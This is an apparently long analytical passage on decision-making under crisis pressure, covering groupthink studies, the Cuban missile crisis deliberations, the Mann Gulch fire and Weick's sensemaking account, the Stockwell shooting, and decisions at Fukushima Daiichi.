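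In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow built on the 19 crises to examine which conditions came before the errors. They identified five: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity. Recent failure and similarity among group members, which Janis had expected to matter, did not correlate with faulty decisions. The findings on leadership and procedures are the most useful, because closed-mindedness is hard to tell apart from the biased use of information it is supposed to explain.

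Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded the process from case studies and got the outcome ratings from a survey of 21 foreign policy experts. Group structure and the way the group handled information were both significantly related to national interests and the level of conflict. Features of the situation mattered very little for either the outcome or the quality of information processing. Their later book covers 39 cases across nine administrations, and Fulton (2010) praises its thorough statistics in a review.

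If that is right, leaders have more control over the quality of their decisions than the pressure of events might suggest, because they can change how their group works but not what an opponent does. The evidence that pressure itself is harmless is weaker. With only 31 cases, a simple correlation below about 0.36 is not statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Survey ratings by separate experts only partly protect the results, because an expert who remembers a decision as chaotic may also rate its outcome more harshly.

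## The Cuban missile crisis deliberations

President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, so historians can follow the American side almost hour by hour. People who argue that leaders decide better with more time often cite this case, partly because of Robert Kennedy's remark about what might have happened with only twenty-four hours to decide. Historians can use the tapes to test that remark.

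### Thirteen days

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on Sunday, 14 October 1962. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Kennedy on Tuesday morning, and a group of advisers met just before noon. They included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group became known as ExComm, short for Executive Committee of the National Security Council, a name it did not receive until 22 October.

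The first meeting lasted 67 minutes, according to the clock times in the CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962). The president listed three options: an air strike on the missiles, a wider strike that would also hit airfields and air defenses, and that wider strike with a blockade. His brother added invasion. Rusk had also suggested warning allies and Khrushchev first. In the JFK Library transcript, the president ends by treating the smallest strike as settled: "We're certainly going to do number one."

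That evening McNamara described another option, recorded in Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The United States would search ships for offensive weapons, watch the island constantly, and threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear strike if anyone prepared to launch the missiles. He said this plan might look better after people had worked on the others, though he did not call it a good one.

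| Date | What the advisers learned | How the argument stood |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16 | Medium-range missiles might be ready in two weeks | Most favored an air strike |
| Thursday 18 | Cuba also had sites for longer-range missiles, and 16 to 32 missiles might be ready in about a week | McNamara and Taylor thought an attack would have to end in invasion; by night a majority favored a blockade |
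| Friday 19 | | The Joint Chiefs pressed for an attack; the other advisers split up to write rival plans |
| Saturday 20 | Sixteen missiles were operational | Kennedy chose a blockade and kept an air strike in reserve |
| Monday 22 | | Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine" |
| Wednesday 24 | Soviet ships carrying weapons had turned back | The blockade took effect |
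| Saturday 27 | Khrushchev asked for American missiles to leave Turkey; a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 | Kennedy held off from striking back and offered not to invade |
| Sunday 28 | Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles | |

Kennedy made his choice after about four days and eight hours, and told the public two days later. On the first day he guessed that the news would stay secret for two or three days, and McNamara guessed a week. To avoid suspicion, Kennedy kept his campaign engagements, and on Thursday night ten men, including the driver, squeezed into one car so that reporters would not see a line of limousines. By Saturday the press was close to uncovering the story, and Kennedy personally asked several newspapers to delay publishing it.

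### What the extra days changed

According to Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001), new photographs on Thursday at first made several advisers more warlike rather than more cautious. McNamara had come to think that if the United States attacked at all, only a full invasion made sense. Taylor said that bombing could not destroy "a hole in the ground," so air power could not stop the Soviets from building the longer-range sites.

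Those arguments also made a quick, clean strike seem less plausible. On 17 October, planners estimated that attacking the medium-range missiles and nuclear storage sites would take 52 sorties, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*. Four days later, the estimate was about 250 sorties against the launchers at eight or nine known sites and another 100 to suppress their defenses, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. By then, George Ball, the under secretary of state, had compared an attack without warning to Pearl Harbor, and McNamara had pointed out that it would kill several hundred Soviet citizens. Llewellyn Thompson, the group's expert on the Soviet Union, preferred a blockade because Khrushchev could back down from it more easily.

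The extra days also gave each side time to write its plan. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) describes how the advisers split into groups on Friday and drafted the president's speech and the actions that should follow it. The groups then swapped papers, criticized each other's plans, and handed them back for answers. The supporters of a blockade had to say how the navy would stop ships and when it would use force, and the supporters of a strike had to say what they would tell Khrushchev. On Saturday the president read a draft for each course.

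It is harder to say how much this procedure influenced his choice. The historian Sheldon Stern writes for History News Network that Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs on Friday to tell them he had decided to begin with a blockade, not to consult them. If so, he had largely made up his mind before the groups exchanged papers, and the exchange mainly improved a plan he already preferred. He still kept the strike as an option, and according to JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), he wanted to be able to attack the missiles by Monday or Tuesday.

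The president stayed away from many of the meetings, partly to keep up appearances and partly so that people would speak freely. Robert Kennedy recalls a cabinet officer who agreed on a recommendation with him and then argued the opposite a few minutes later, having worked out what the president wanted to hear. He also says that the advisers spoke as equals, without a chairman. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who attended some of the meetings and favored a strike, remembered them as repetitive and leaderless. There is no tape to check these accounts against, because the recorder was in the White House and these meetings took place at the State Department, so the part of the process that people most often recommend has the weakest record.

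On the first morning of deliberations, McNamara said that any air strike must come before the missiles became operational, because afterwards nobody could promise to destroy them before a launch. By Saturday, intelligence briefers counted sixteen operational missiles. By McNamara's rule, the group had deliberated too long to use an air strike, one of its main options. Taylor still argued that day that the group had a last chance to destroy the missiles.

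Kennedy did not bargain privately with Moscow in the first week. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House on Thursday, Kennedy did not mention the photographs. Because the blockade stopped short of an attack, it left time after the speech for private letters and talks about the missiles. Khrushchev needed that time too, and notes of the Soviet leaders' meetings indicate that by 25 October he was ready to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba.

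### If Kennedy had had twenty-four hours

Robert Kennedy wrote that if the deliberations had become public and the president had had to decide within a day, the course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks." The claim that the course would have been different has much better support than the claim that it would have been riskier. On the first day the president was sure the United States would carry out at least a limited strike. That evening he could not see why Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba, and said it was as if the United States had put a large number in Turkey. "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy answered. McNamara told the meeting that nobody had properly considered the consequences of any of the options. The Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* also quotes a speech in Robert Kennedy's papers announcing that the air force had already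 attacked.

Even so, a strike ordered on Tuesday would not have happened on Wednesday. McNamara said on Tuesday evening that the earliest good date for a strike was Saturday, with the final decision on Friday. If the secret had held, Kennedy could have ordered a strike on the first day and called it off as late as Friday. The danger in Robert Kennedy's scenario comes as much from publicity as from time pressure, because once the Soviets knew, they could hide the missiles or prepare them for firing.

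The claim about greater risk depends on how Khrushchev would have responded to a strike. McNamara expected a strong response. Dillon thought a quick strike, with a statement that nothing more would follow, might let the Soviets back off, and on Thursday the president saw some advantage in an attack that was over before anyone could react. An early strike would also have hit the missiles before most of them were ready. These are serious arguments for a strike, and nobody can know how one would have turned out. But information about the Soviet forces in Cuba that came out decades later makes a strike look more dangerous than the advisers thought, which supports Robert Kennedy's view for reasons he did not know.

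His own statements during the crisis lend his remark some support. On the first evening he asked whether the United States should "just get into it, and get it over with," and wondered about finding a pretext, such as a sunken ship. If the group had voted that night, he might well have chosen the greater risk himself.

### What the memoir left out

Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, which the president's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen helped put together, gives little hint of this. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to the memoir. The historian Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that Robert Kennedy had stopped the "air strike madness in its tracks." Stern, the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes, says in another History News Network article that the first day's recordings immediately shook his trust in such accounts.

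Robert Kennedy argued for both force and restraint during the deliberations, though in his memoir he appears as a steady advocate of restraint. On the first morning, he warned that a wide strike would "kill an awful lot of people." On 19 October, according to History News Network, he argued that it would be better for the next generation if the United States faced the Soviet threat and eliminated it immediately. According to the minutes for the next day, he called the crisis the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, but also proposed starting with a blockade and striking only if the Soviets kept building, to avoid another Pearl Harbor.

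Other participants misremembered too. McNamara later told Time that he knew Kennedy would choose the blockade when General Walter Sweeney, who would have led the strike, admitted that a few missiles might survive. But Sweeney met the president on Sunday, and the minutes show that Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday, when McNamara himself had said that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. Sweeney's answer may have ended any remaining doubts, but it can't have been why Kennedy chose the blockade.

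The memoir's most important omission is the secret deal over the American missiles in Turkey. On 27 October, after ExComm had argued for hours over Khrushchev's demand that they be removed, the president took about nine advisers into the Oval Office. They agreed that his brother Robert should tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would leave Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The rest of ExComm, including the vice president and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not know about the promise. In the published memoir, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no trade, but adds that the missiles will soon be gone anyway. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that the original diary had been more explicit and that he had edited it.

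This weakens the case for ExComm as a model, since a smaller group settled a central part of the bargain in under an hour. It also misled a generation of officials, who could conclude that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat. But the quick decision followed days of discussion. On Thursday the 18th the president had said on tape that withdrawing the missiles in Turkey was the only concession that made sense as a way out for Khrushchev. On Sunday the 21st he asked an assistant defense secretary to study withdrawing them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

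### What nobody in Washington knew

Kennedy and his advisers did not know some of the most dangerous facts. On 20 October McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000, but there were about 42,000. They had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against an invasion force or a fleet, and Americans learned of these only in 1992. Moscow had told its commander not to use them without permission, so an invasion would not necessarily have started a nuclear war. But McNamara and Taylor discussed invading without knowing how large a Soviet force their troops would have faced or that it had these weapons.

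Information also arrived late. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that on 24 October the president approved orders to stop Soviet ships that had already turned around, because reports from navy planes took hours to reach him. That day he also agreed that the navy should force Soviet submarines to surface. Nobody in the room knew that each of the four submarines near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo.

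On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew was exhausted, overheated and out of touch with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners doubted parts of this story. Arkhipov's 1997 account, which the National Security Archive published in English in 2022, places the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired close by, which could have led a captain to think war had begun. The accounts disagree about how near anyone came to firing, but in all of them the outcome depended on a few tired men whom advisers in Washington could not have consulted.

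On the morning of 27 October, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow. ExComm had agreed on 23 October that if this happened, bombers would destroy an antiaircraft site once the president gave permission. By Robert Kennedy's account, nearly everyone in the group wanted to attack the next morning, but the president refused. These advisers had been deliberating for eleven days, and the additional time had not made them cautious as a group.

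### Judging from one success

Acheson reviewed *Thirteen Days* in 1969 and credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck." Sorensen reported that the president had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If that estimate was right, the peaceful ending is weak evidence that the group's method of making decisions was good. This would remain true even if Welch's dispute with Herek and colleagues about how well Kennedy's group decided were settled.

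The record of the discussions is better evidence that time helped than the outcome of the crisis is. At midday on Tuesday, the president was sure of an air strike. Over the next few days, his advisers found flaws in it, and a less drastic option grew from a sketch into a plan. This is good reason to believe that time can improve a decision in this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens or whether three days would have done as well as four.

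The Soviet side of the same crisis suggests that more time does not by itself lead to good decisions. Khrushchev had months to plan the deployment, but it went badly, as the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok described in 2023 using military files that Russia had released the year before. Planners assumed that palm trees would hide the missiles, but the general commanding the missile division later reported that the trees gave little cover. Secrecy had limited the plan to a few people, so anyone who knew the island had little chance to object. The Russian defense ministry chose which files to release, and its selection may make particular people look better or worse, but the American photographs confirm that the Soviets hid the sites poorly.

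Kennedy's own government had made a similar mistake. It had almost three months to examine the Bay of Pigs plan before the landing in April 1961, and Robert Kennedy recalls that his brother's advisers were nearly unanimous in supporting it, or at least that anyone who disagreed kept quiet.

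## When a crisis fits no familiar category: the Mann Gulch fire

Kennedy's advisers argued for days about how to respond, but by the end of their first meeting they agreed that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. In some emergencies, the people deciding don't agree on even that much. They still have to work out what is going on, and so what there is to decide, a process called sensemaking. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick made this idea famous with a study of the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 men in Montana in 1949.

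### The fire crosses the gulch

Mann Gulch is a steep valley that narrows as it runs down to the Missouri River. On 5 August 1949, when nearby Helena reached 97°F, 15 smokejumpers, who parachute to remote fires to put them out while they are small, landed near its upper end. Lightning had started the fire on the ridge to the south. The crew's radio broke in the drop and turbulence scattered their gear, but nobody was very worried. Robert Sallee, who was on his first fire jump, testified that the fire was just creeping along (transcript in the U.S. Forest Service's *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire*, 1949).

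The foreman, Wagner Dodge, went ahead to see who was shouting near the fire and met James Harrison, a forest guard who had been fighting it alone for about four hours. The heat kept them about 100 feet from the flames. Dodge decided to get everyone out of the canyon and perhaps attack the fire from behind. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew along the north slope toward the river, then went back with Harrison for food. They caught up with the others at about 5:40. By then the wind had carried burning debris to the mouth of the gulch and started new fires between the crew and the river.

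*Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) reconstructs the next few minutes from survivors' accounts, evidence from the site and mathematical models of how fires spread.

| Time | What happened | Distance from the crew to the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 5:45 | Dodge saw fire ahead and turned the crew back up the gulch | 150 to 200 yards |
| 5:53 | Dodge told the men to drop their heavy tools | 75 to 100 yards |
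| 5:55 | Dodge came out of the trees and set fire to the grass | 50 yards |
| 5:56 | The fire caught the slowest men | None |
| 5:57 | The fire caught the four men who had run farthest | None |

Dodge had never set an escape fire, and he could not recall anyone teaching him how. He thought that if he burned off a patch of grass, the main fire would have nothing to burn there, and he called to the men to join him in the burned area. Someone reportedly answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and nobody joined him. Dodge lay face down in the ashes while the fire passed over him, and got up unhurt.

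Sallee thought Dodge wanted the crew to run up beside the new fire, which would slow the main one. He and Walter Rumsey ran straight up the slope, squeezed through a crack in the cliff at the top, and took shelter on a rockslide. Hellman also got over the ridge, but he and Joseph Sylvia died of their burns the next day. The other 11 died on the hillside.

The times are less certain than they appear in the table. Rothermel's timeline depends on Harrison's watch, which stopped at 5:56, but another recovered watch read 5:42, and Sallee put the escape fire at about 6:05. The order of events and the distances are more certain, since Dodge and Sallee gave similar figures.

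### Weick's explanation

In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argues that the crew lost its shared understanding of the fire and its structure as a group, and that each loss made the other worse. He relied on *Young Men and Fire* (1992) by Norman Maclean, a retired English professor who spent his last years investigating the disaster.

The men expected a "10:00 fire," one they could surround by ten o'clock the next morning. As the fire grew, they also saw Dodge and Harrison stop to eat and a jumper named David Navon take photographs, which seemed reassuring. Meanwhile the crew's roles were breaking down. Hellman normally walked at the back, repeating orders and checking that the men understood them, but when he had to lead, nobody did that job. Then Dodge told the men to throw away their tools, and Weick thinks that firefighters without tools no longer knew who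 they were. By the time Dodge lit the grass, his order to join him sounded like madness to them.

Confusion weakens the roles in a crew like this, which leaves each man with fewer ways to resolve his own confusion. Weick borrows Freud's idea that panic follows when a group falls apart, because people who feel alone think the danger is greater. A more resilient group would respond to confusion by paying closer attention to one another. A jumper who couldn't see why the crew had turned around would ask the man in front, and the answer would help them both.

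The second half of *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* proposes four sources of such resilience:

- Improvisation. People who often have to make do with what is at hand are more likely to invent something like Dodge's fire, or to recognize it when someone else does.
- A role system that each member keeps in mind. If the second in command is missing, anyone can start repeating orders, and anyone can ask what the foreman would do.
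- An attitude of wisdom. Wise people act on what they know while doubting that it is complete, because too much confidence and too much caution both make people less curious.
- Respectful interaction. Members take one another's reports seriously, report honestly themselves, and don't discard their own perceptions.

Dodge's invention is a problem for threat-rigidity because he had never practiced it. Weick acknowledges this and suggests that Dodge combined familiar rules, such as starting a backfire and turning into the fire, in a new way. The other three sources of resilience are harder to find in the events. Weick says that Sallee and Rumsey survived because they stuck together, and Sallee did make Rumsey get up when Rumsey collapsed just over the ridge. But a third man, Eldon Diettert, climbed with them almost to the top, then went around the rocks instead of through the crack, and died.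 The three men were together for most of the climb, so their route probably mattered more than staying together.

### Could they have outrun it?

Rothermel subtitled his report "A Race That Couldn't Be Won." The crew moved faster on each part of the retreat, but the fire sped up more.

| Part of the retreat | Distance | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
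| From turning back to dropping the tools | 450 yards | 170 | 170 to 280 |
| From dropping the tools to Dodge's fire | 240 yards | 360 | 360 to 610 |
| The slowest men, after Dodge's fire | 100 yards | 400 | 600 to 750 |

After 5:53, running faster along the slope would hardly have helped. The four fastest men would have had to average more than five miles an hour over steep, rocky ground to get as far as they did, but the fire still caught them about a minute after the others.

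The men moved more slowly in the first eight minutes, when they were still carrying packs and tools. Rothermel suspects that they did not yet realize how serious their position was. At the 360 feet a minute they managed on the next stretch, they would have covered the first 1,350 feet in less than four minutes and reached the site of the escape fire about four minutes sooner. Sallee estimated that the ridge was 200 yards above that site, so with the extra time they could have reached the ridge at 150 feet a minute. Even that pace would have been hard on such a steep slope, and Dodge saw fire at the head of the canyon too, so nobody can say how many would have lived. But dropping the tools at 5:45 would have given them a much better chance than any choice they made ten minutes later.

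Dodge could have burned the grass at 5:45, when the crew turned around. The chairman of the hearing pointed out that the grass there was similar and asked whether Dodge had considered burning it then. Dodge said he hadn't thought it was absolutely necessary yet.

Dodge also misjudged the ground ahead. He was heading for the grass to get away from the heavy timber across the canyon, which could burn very hot. But fire moves faster through grass, where fewer trees block the wind, so the route took the crew into greater danger. Whiteman and Cooper (2011), in *Ecological Sensemaking*, reanalyzed the disaster and concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to how people make sense of landscapes. The grass also made Dodge's fire possible, since a fire in timber would have burned too slowly to clear a refuge.

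The refuge was probably big enough for everyone. Martin Alexander and colleagues estimated that the burned patch measured about 120 by 86 feet when the main fire reached it, according to Wildfire Today. The official inquiry concluded that the men would have lived if they had joined Dodge, and Sallee thought so too. But they would have had to understand within seconds what he was doing.

### What the survivors said

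Thomas Basbøll, a persistent critic of Weick's scholarship, points out in *reading for sensemaking* (2009) that Weick's study takes its facts from one book. He also objects that it gets some of them wrong. According to *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), smokejumpers called every fire a 10:00 fire, so the phrase was not a judgment about this one, and the crew gave up the goal of finishing by morning once they saw the conditions in the gulch. *Error and Blame, part 4* (2015) adds that, according to Maclean, the men did not panic.

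The U.S. Forest Service testimony, taken seven weeks after the fire, supports much of this. Asked about signs of panic, Sallee said the men "all seemed to act fairly cool." Dodge said he had wanted to get out of the canyon from the moment he rejoined his crew, so he was hardly clinging to the idea that the fire was routine. By Sallee's account, Hellman repeated the order to drop the tools and then stopped to hurry the others along, as a second in command should. However, Dodge remembered that Hellman was at the front with him when Dodge lit the grass, and the board didn't settle whose account was right.

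Other parts of the testimony support Weick. Dodge knew only three of his men by name and had never fought a fire with them. He spoke to nobody between turning the crew around and telling them to drop their tools. Sallee and Rumsey both said the crew had not worried about their safety before the turn. Weick was probably right that the men understood the danger too late and that hardly anyone explained it to them, but there is little evidence that they panicked or that losing their tools confused them about who they were.

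The witnesses also disagreed about whether the men understood the escape fire. Sallee thought that most of them did and chose the ridge because it "looked so close," which would mean they knew their options and picked the wrong one. But Sallee was well ahead of most of the crew, and he admitted that he hadn't understood the fire himself until he looked back from the top. Rumsey testified that he wasn't sure he had understood its purpose either. They were the only men besides Dodge who lived to testify, so it seems more likely that many of the others didn't see the ashes as a way out.

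The smokejumpers' choice to run for the ridge was reasonable given their training. Instructors had taught them that a fire slows down at the top of a ridge, and nobody had told them about escape fires. Like experienced commanders, they matched the fire to a known pattern and acted on it.

Better preparation can make a strange situation recognizable. In 1985 the Butte fire in Idaho trapped 73 firefighters in forest that burned even more intensely than Mann Gulch. They had cleared safety zones larger than football fields beforehand, and they carried reflective shelters they had trained to use. Although many were badly frightened, nobody ran, and only five needed hospital treatment. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the zones and shelters. Rothermel notes that these crews belonged to a large organization that had been at the fire for some time, whereas Dodge's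 men had just arrived. Still, the comparison suggests that a crew can follow a surprising order more easily if it has practiced the response.

### The Stockwell shooting

In 2005, police in London mistakenly placed an innocent man in a familiar category. Investigators, a criminal court and an inquest examined the case, so its record is much fuller than Mann Gulch's.

On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, and on 21 July other men tried to set off bombs that failed to explode properly. A gym card in one of the abandoned bags led police to a block of flats in south London. At about 9:30 the next morning, Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician who lived in the same block, left for work. The officer watching the door was relieving himself and did not film him, but suggested that someone else take a look. Other officers followed him onto a bus. He got off at Brixton,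 found the Underground station closed, and got back on. Some officers took this as an attempt to lose anyone following him, though any passenger who wanted the Underground had reason to do the same. About half an hour after he left home, firearms officers who believed he was a suicide bomber shot him dead on a train at Stockwell station.

The surveillance officers had never firmly identified him as the suspect. In 2008 the inquest jury found that the command team had not received an accurate account of the officers' views, and that this had contributed to his death. It also blamed the failure to stop him before he reached public transport. The plan had been to stop people at a safe distance from the flats, but the firearms team arrived too late. Officers could have checked his identity on the street, where a mistake would have done little harm. On the train, they thought a moment's delay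 might kill everyone in the carriage. The jury could not decide whether the pressure on the police after the July attacks had contributed to his death.

For someone certain that a man is about to set off a bomb, shooting him at once is a defensible choice, so comparing more options on the train would probably not have saved de Menezes. A clear report of how unsure the surveillance officers were might have saved him, if it had come early enough for someone to check. People who misread a situation can choose carefully and still do terrible harm, as engineers can when they wrongly believe that a reactor's cooling system is working. At Mann Gulch, Dodge understood the danger better than his men did, and they needed to hear what he knew while they still had several minutes to act on it.

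## Fukushima Daiichi: decisions at the plant, the utility and the prime minister's office

In March 2011, engineers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan believed for about eight hours that one reactor's cooling system was working, though it had almost certainly stopped when a tsunami flooded the plant. Masao Yoshida, who managed the plant for its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), led the response on site. TEPCO executives and Prime Minister Naoto Kan followed it from Tokyo, more than 200 kilometers away, and sometimes tried to direct it.

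Several groups investigated, and they disagree about whether the politicians helped. The government appointed an Investigation Committee, which interviewed 772 people (Hatamura, 2012, *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura*). Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own commission, a private foundation called the Rebuild Japan Initiative sponsored an independent one, and TEPCO conducted an internal investigation. Yoshida testified to the government's committee in 2011 and died of cancer in 2013. The Japan Times (2014) reported that he had wanted his testimony kept confidential because it might contain mistakes from the confusion of those days, but newspapers obtained it and the government decided to release it.

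### What the tsunami took away

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on Friday, 11 March, and cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. An hour later, Unit 1 was still giving off around 20 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour. Unless someone replaces that water, the fuel overheats and melts.

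About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the generators that powered the main cooling pumps. At Units 1 and 2 it also knocked out the batteries that ran the instruments, valve controls and lights. Operators worked by flashlight and could not read the water level or tell which valves were open. Workers took batteries from parked cars to get a few gauges working again. Unit 3 kept some battery power for more than a day.

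| Time | Decision | Who made it | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 18:25 | Close a valve on Unit 1's condenser | Control-room operators | How much water the reactor still held |
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate everyone within 3 km | Kan | That Unit 1 was in more danger than Unit 2 |
| 12 March, 0:06 | Prepare to vent Unit 1 | Yoshida | That the work would take 14 hours |
| 12 March, 5:44 | Evacuate everyone within 10 km | Kan | When the venting would start |
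| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate everyone within 20 km | Kan | What the explosion at Unit 1 had damaged |
| 12 March, about 19:25 | Keep pumping seawater into Unit 1 | Yoshida | Whether Kan would approve |
| 13 March, 2:42 | Turn off Unit 3's cooling pump | Control-room operators | Whether its replacement would work |
| 15 March, about 5:30 | Open a joint headquarters | Kan, with TEPCO's president | Whether Unit 2 would hold |

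### The condenser at Unit 1

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which carries steam from the reactor through pipes in a tank of cool water, where it condenses and runs back down into the reactor. It needs no pump, but its valves must be open. Operators had been switching it on and off since the earthquake, and it was off when the tsunami arrived. The Science Council of Japan (2017) concluded that the loss of power then made other valves close almost completely.

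At 18:18 a few indicator lights came back on and showed that valves were closed. Operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. Fearing the tank was empty and the pipes might break, they closed a valve again at 18:25. By then the operators had good reason to think the condenser was not cooling the reactor, but this never reached Yoshida's emergency center as their shared view, according to the International House of Japan (2026). One worker asked the center to refill the tank with a diesel pump. Yoshida still presumed the condenser was working, which he later told investigators he regretted, according to *Fukushima plant chief admitted mishandling of reactor cooling system*.

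People in Tokyo were working to a deadline that did not apply to Unit 1. TEPCO engineers told Kan that evening that the batteries for the cooling systems of Units 1 to 3 would last about eight hours, according to the Investigation Committee's *III. Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. Officials therefore concentrated on sending generator trucks before the batteries ran out. But TEPCO's later computer analysis estimated that the water in Unit 1 fell below the top of the fuel about three hours after the earthquake. Meanwhile, the emergency center worried most about Unit 2 because nobody could tell whether its steam-driven pump was working. Workers confirmed at about 2:55 the next morning that it was, and it kept running for almost three days.

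Knowing the truth at 18:25 might not have saved Unit 1. Fire engines could not pump water into a reactor at about 70 times atmospheric pressure, and opening the relief valves to lower the pressure required 120 volts, the equivalent of ten car batteries wired in series. But Yoshida's team could have started hours earlier to look for batteries and clear a path for the fire engines.

### Venting and the prime minister's visit

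Just before midnight, a gauge running on a small generator showed that pressure in Unit 1's containment, the steel vessel around the reactor, was above its design limit. Yoshida realized the condenser had probably failed. At 0:06 he ordered preparations to vent the containment and release radioactive steam so the vessel would not burst. The government agreed within about an hour and a half, and at a press conference soon after 3:00, officials said venting would start shortly.

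When venting did not begin, ministers suspected TEPCO of stalling, and at 6:50 the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, legally ordered the company to vent. The order made no difference, because the valves normally opened with electricity and compressed air, and the plant had no written procedure for opening them without power. Yoshida also waited for word that people living nearby had left, which came at about 9:00. One team then opened a valve by hand in the dark, but a second team turned back because of the radiation. Workers finally borrowed an air compressor, and the pressure fell at about 14:30. An hour later, hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew the top off the reactor building.

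Kan arrived by helicopter in the middle of this, at 7:11, and left about 50 minutes later. He went because so little information was reaching his office, and he didn't send a minister because he thought he knew more about nuclear technology than they did. His chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, warned him that he might face political criticism. The visit took up Yoshida's time at a bad moment, but the dark, the radiation and the evacuation are enough to explain the delay in venting.

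### Three evacuation orders in 21 hours

At 21:23 on 11 March, Kan's government ordered people within 3 km of the plant to leave because of fears for Unit 2. It extended the order to 10 km at 5:44 the next morning, when Unit 1 had still not been vented, and to 20 km at 18:25 that evening, after the explosion. The last order went beyond Japan's emergency plans, which extended only to 10 km.

Circular evacuation zones are quick to draw, but wind doesn't spread radiation evenly. The government had a computer system, SPEEDI, that predicted where a plume would go. Hatamura recalled that officials thought they could not use it for evacuation without data on how much radioactive material the plant was releasing. Some families moved northwest into places that later proved more contaminated than the ones they had left.

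NAIIC, the Diet's commission, found that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the first order went out. At least 60 patients from hospitals and care homes died in March from complications of being moved. Medical staff from the government's local headquarters left one hospital on 15 March before soldiers had finished moving its patients. Evacuating too wide an area was expensive, but healthy adults could later return home. The frailest patients could be in more danger leaving in a hurry without doctors than waiting for a properly equipped ambulance.

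### Seawater

At 14:54 on 12 March, with fresh water running out, Yoshida ordered his crews to pump seawater into Unit 1. The explosion wrecked their hoses, and pumping did not begin until 19:04. Because salt water would ruin the reactor, critics accused TEPCO of holding back to save it. TEPCO replies in *The Decision to Inject Seawater* that it had no other choice once the fresh water was gone.

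In Tokyo, Kan had asked whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and his scientific adviser had not ruled it out. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO engineer at the prime minister's office, phoned Yoshida at about 19:25 and learned that pumping had begun. He told Yoshida to stop because Kan had not approved it, though nobody in Kan's office had ordered a halt. TEPCO's headquarters backed Takekuro. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to give, then loudly ordered a stop over the video link. Pumping continued, and Kan approved it within the hour. TEPCO believed until May that it had stopped for 55 minutes.

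Yoshida's decision to keep pumping was sound, given what he knew, because the reactor needed water and a pump that stopped might not start again. Engineers later found that much of the water had leaked into other pipes before reaching the reactor, so his disobedience probably changed the outcome less than its fame suggests. It also left everyone above him with a false picture of Unit 1.

### Did TEPCO mean to abandon the plant?

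Unit 2's pump failed on 14 March. That night Yoshida thought that everyone except the people controlling the reactors should leave if things got worse. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned the head of the nuclear regulator, then Kaieda and Edano, to ask them to accept a possible evacuation, but he did not clearly say that a core team would stay. Kaieda and Edano took him to mean that TEPCO wanted to pull everyone out, and discussed the request for hours without knowing that workers at Unit 2 were making some progress.

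Edano took the evacuation question to Kan at about 3:00, and Kan immediately refused. Shimizu was summoned to the prime minister's office at about 4:00 and said TEPCO did not have a full evacuation in mind. Kan proposed a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices, and Shimizu agreed. At about 5:30 Kan told the company's staff there that "evacuation is not an option."

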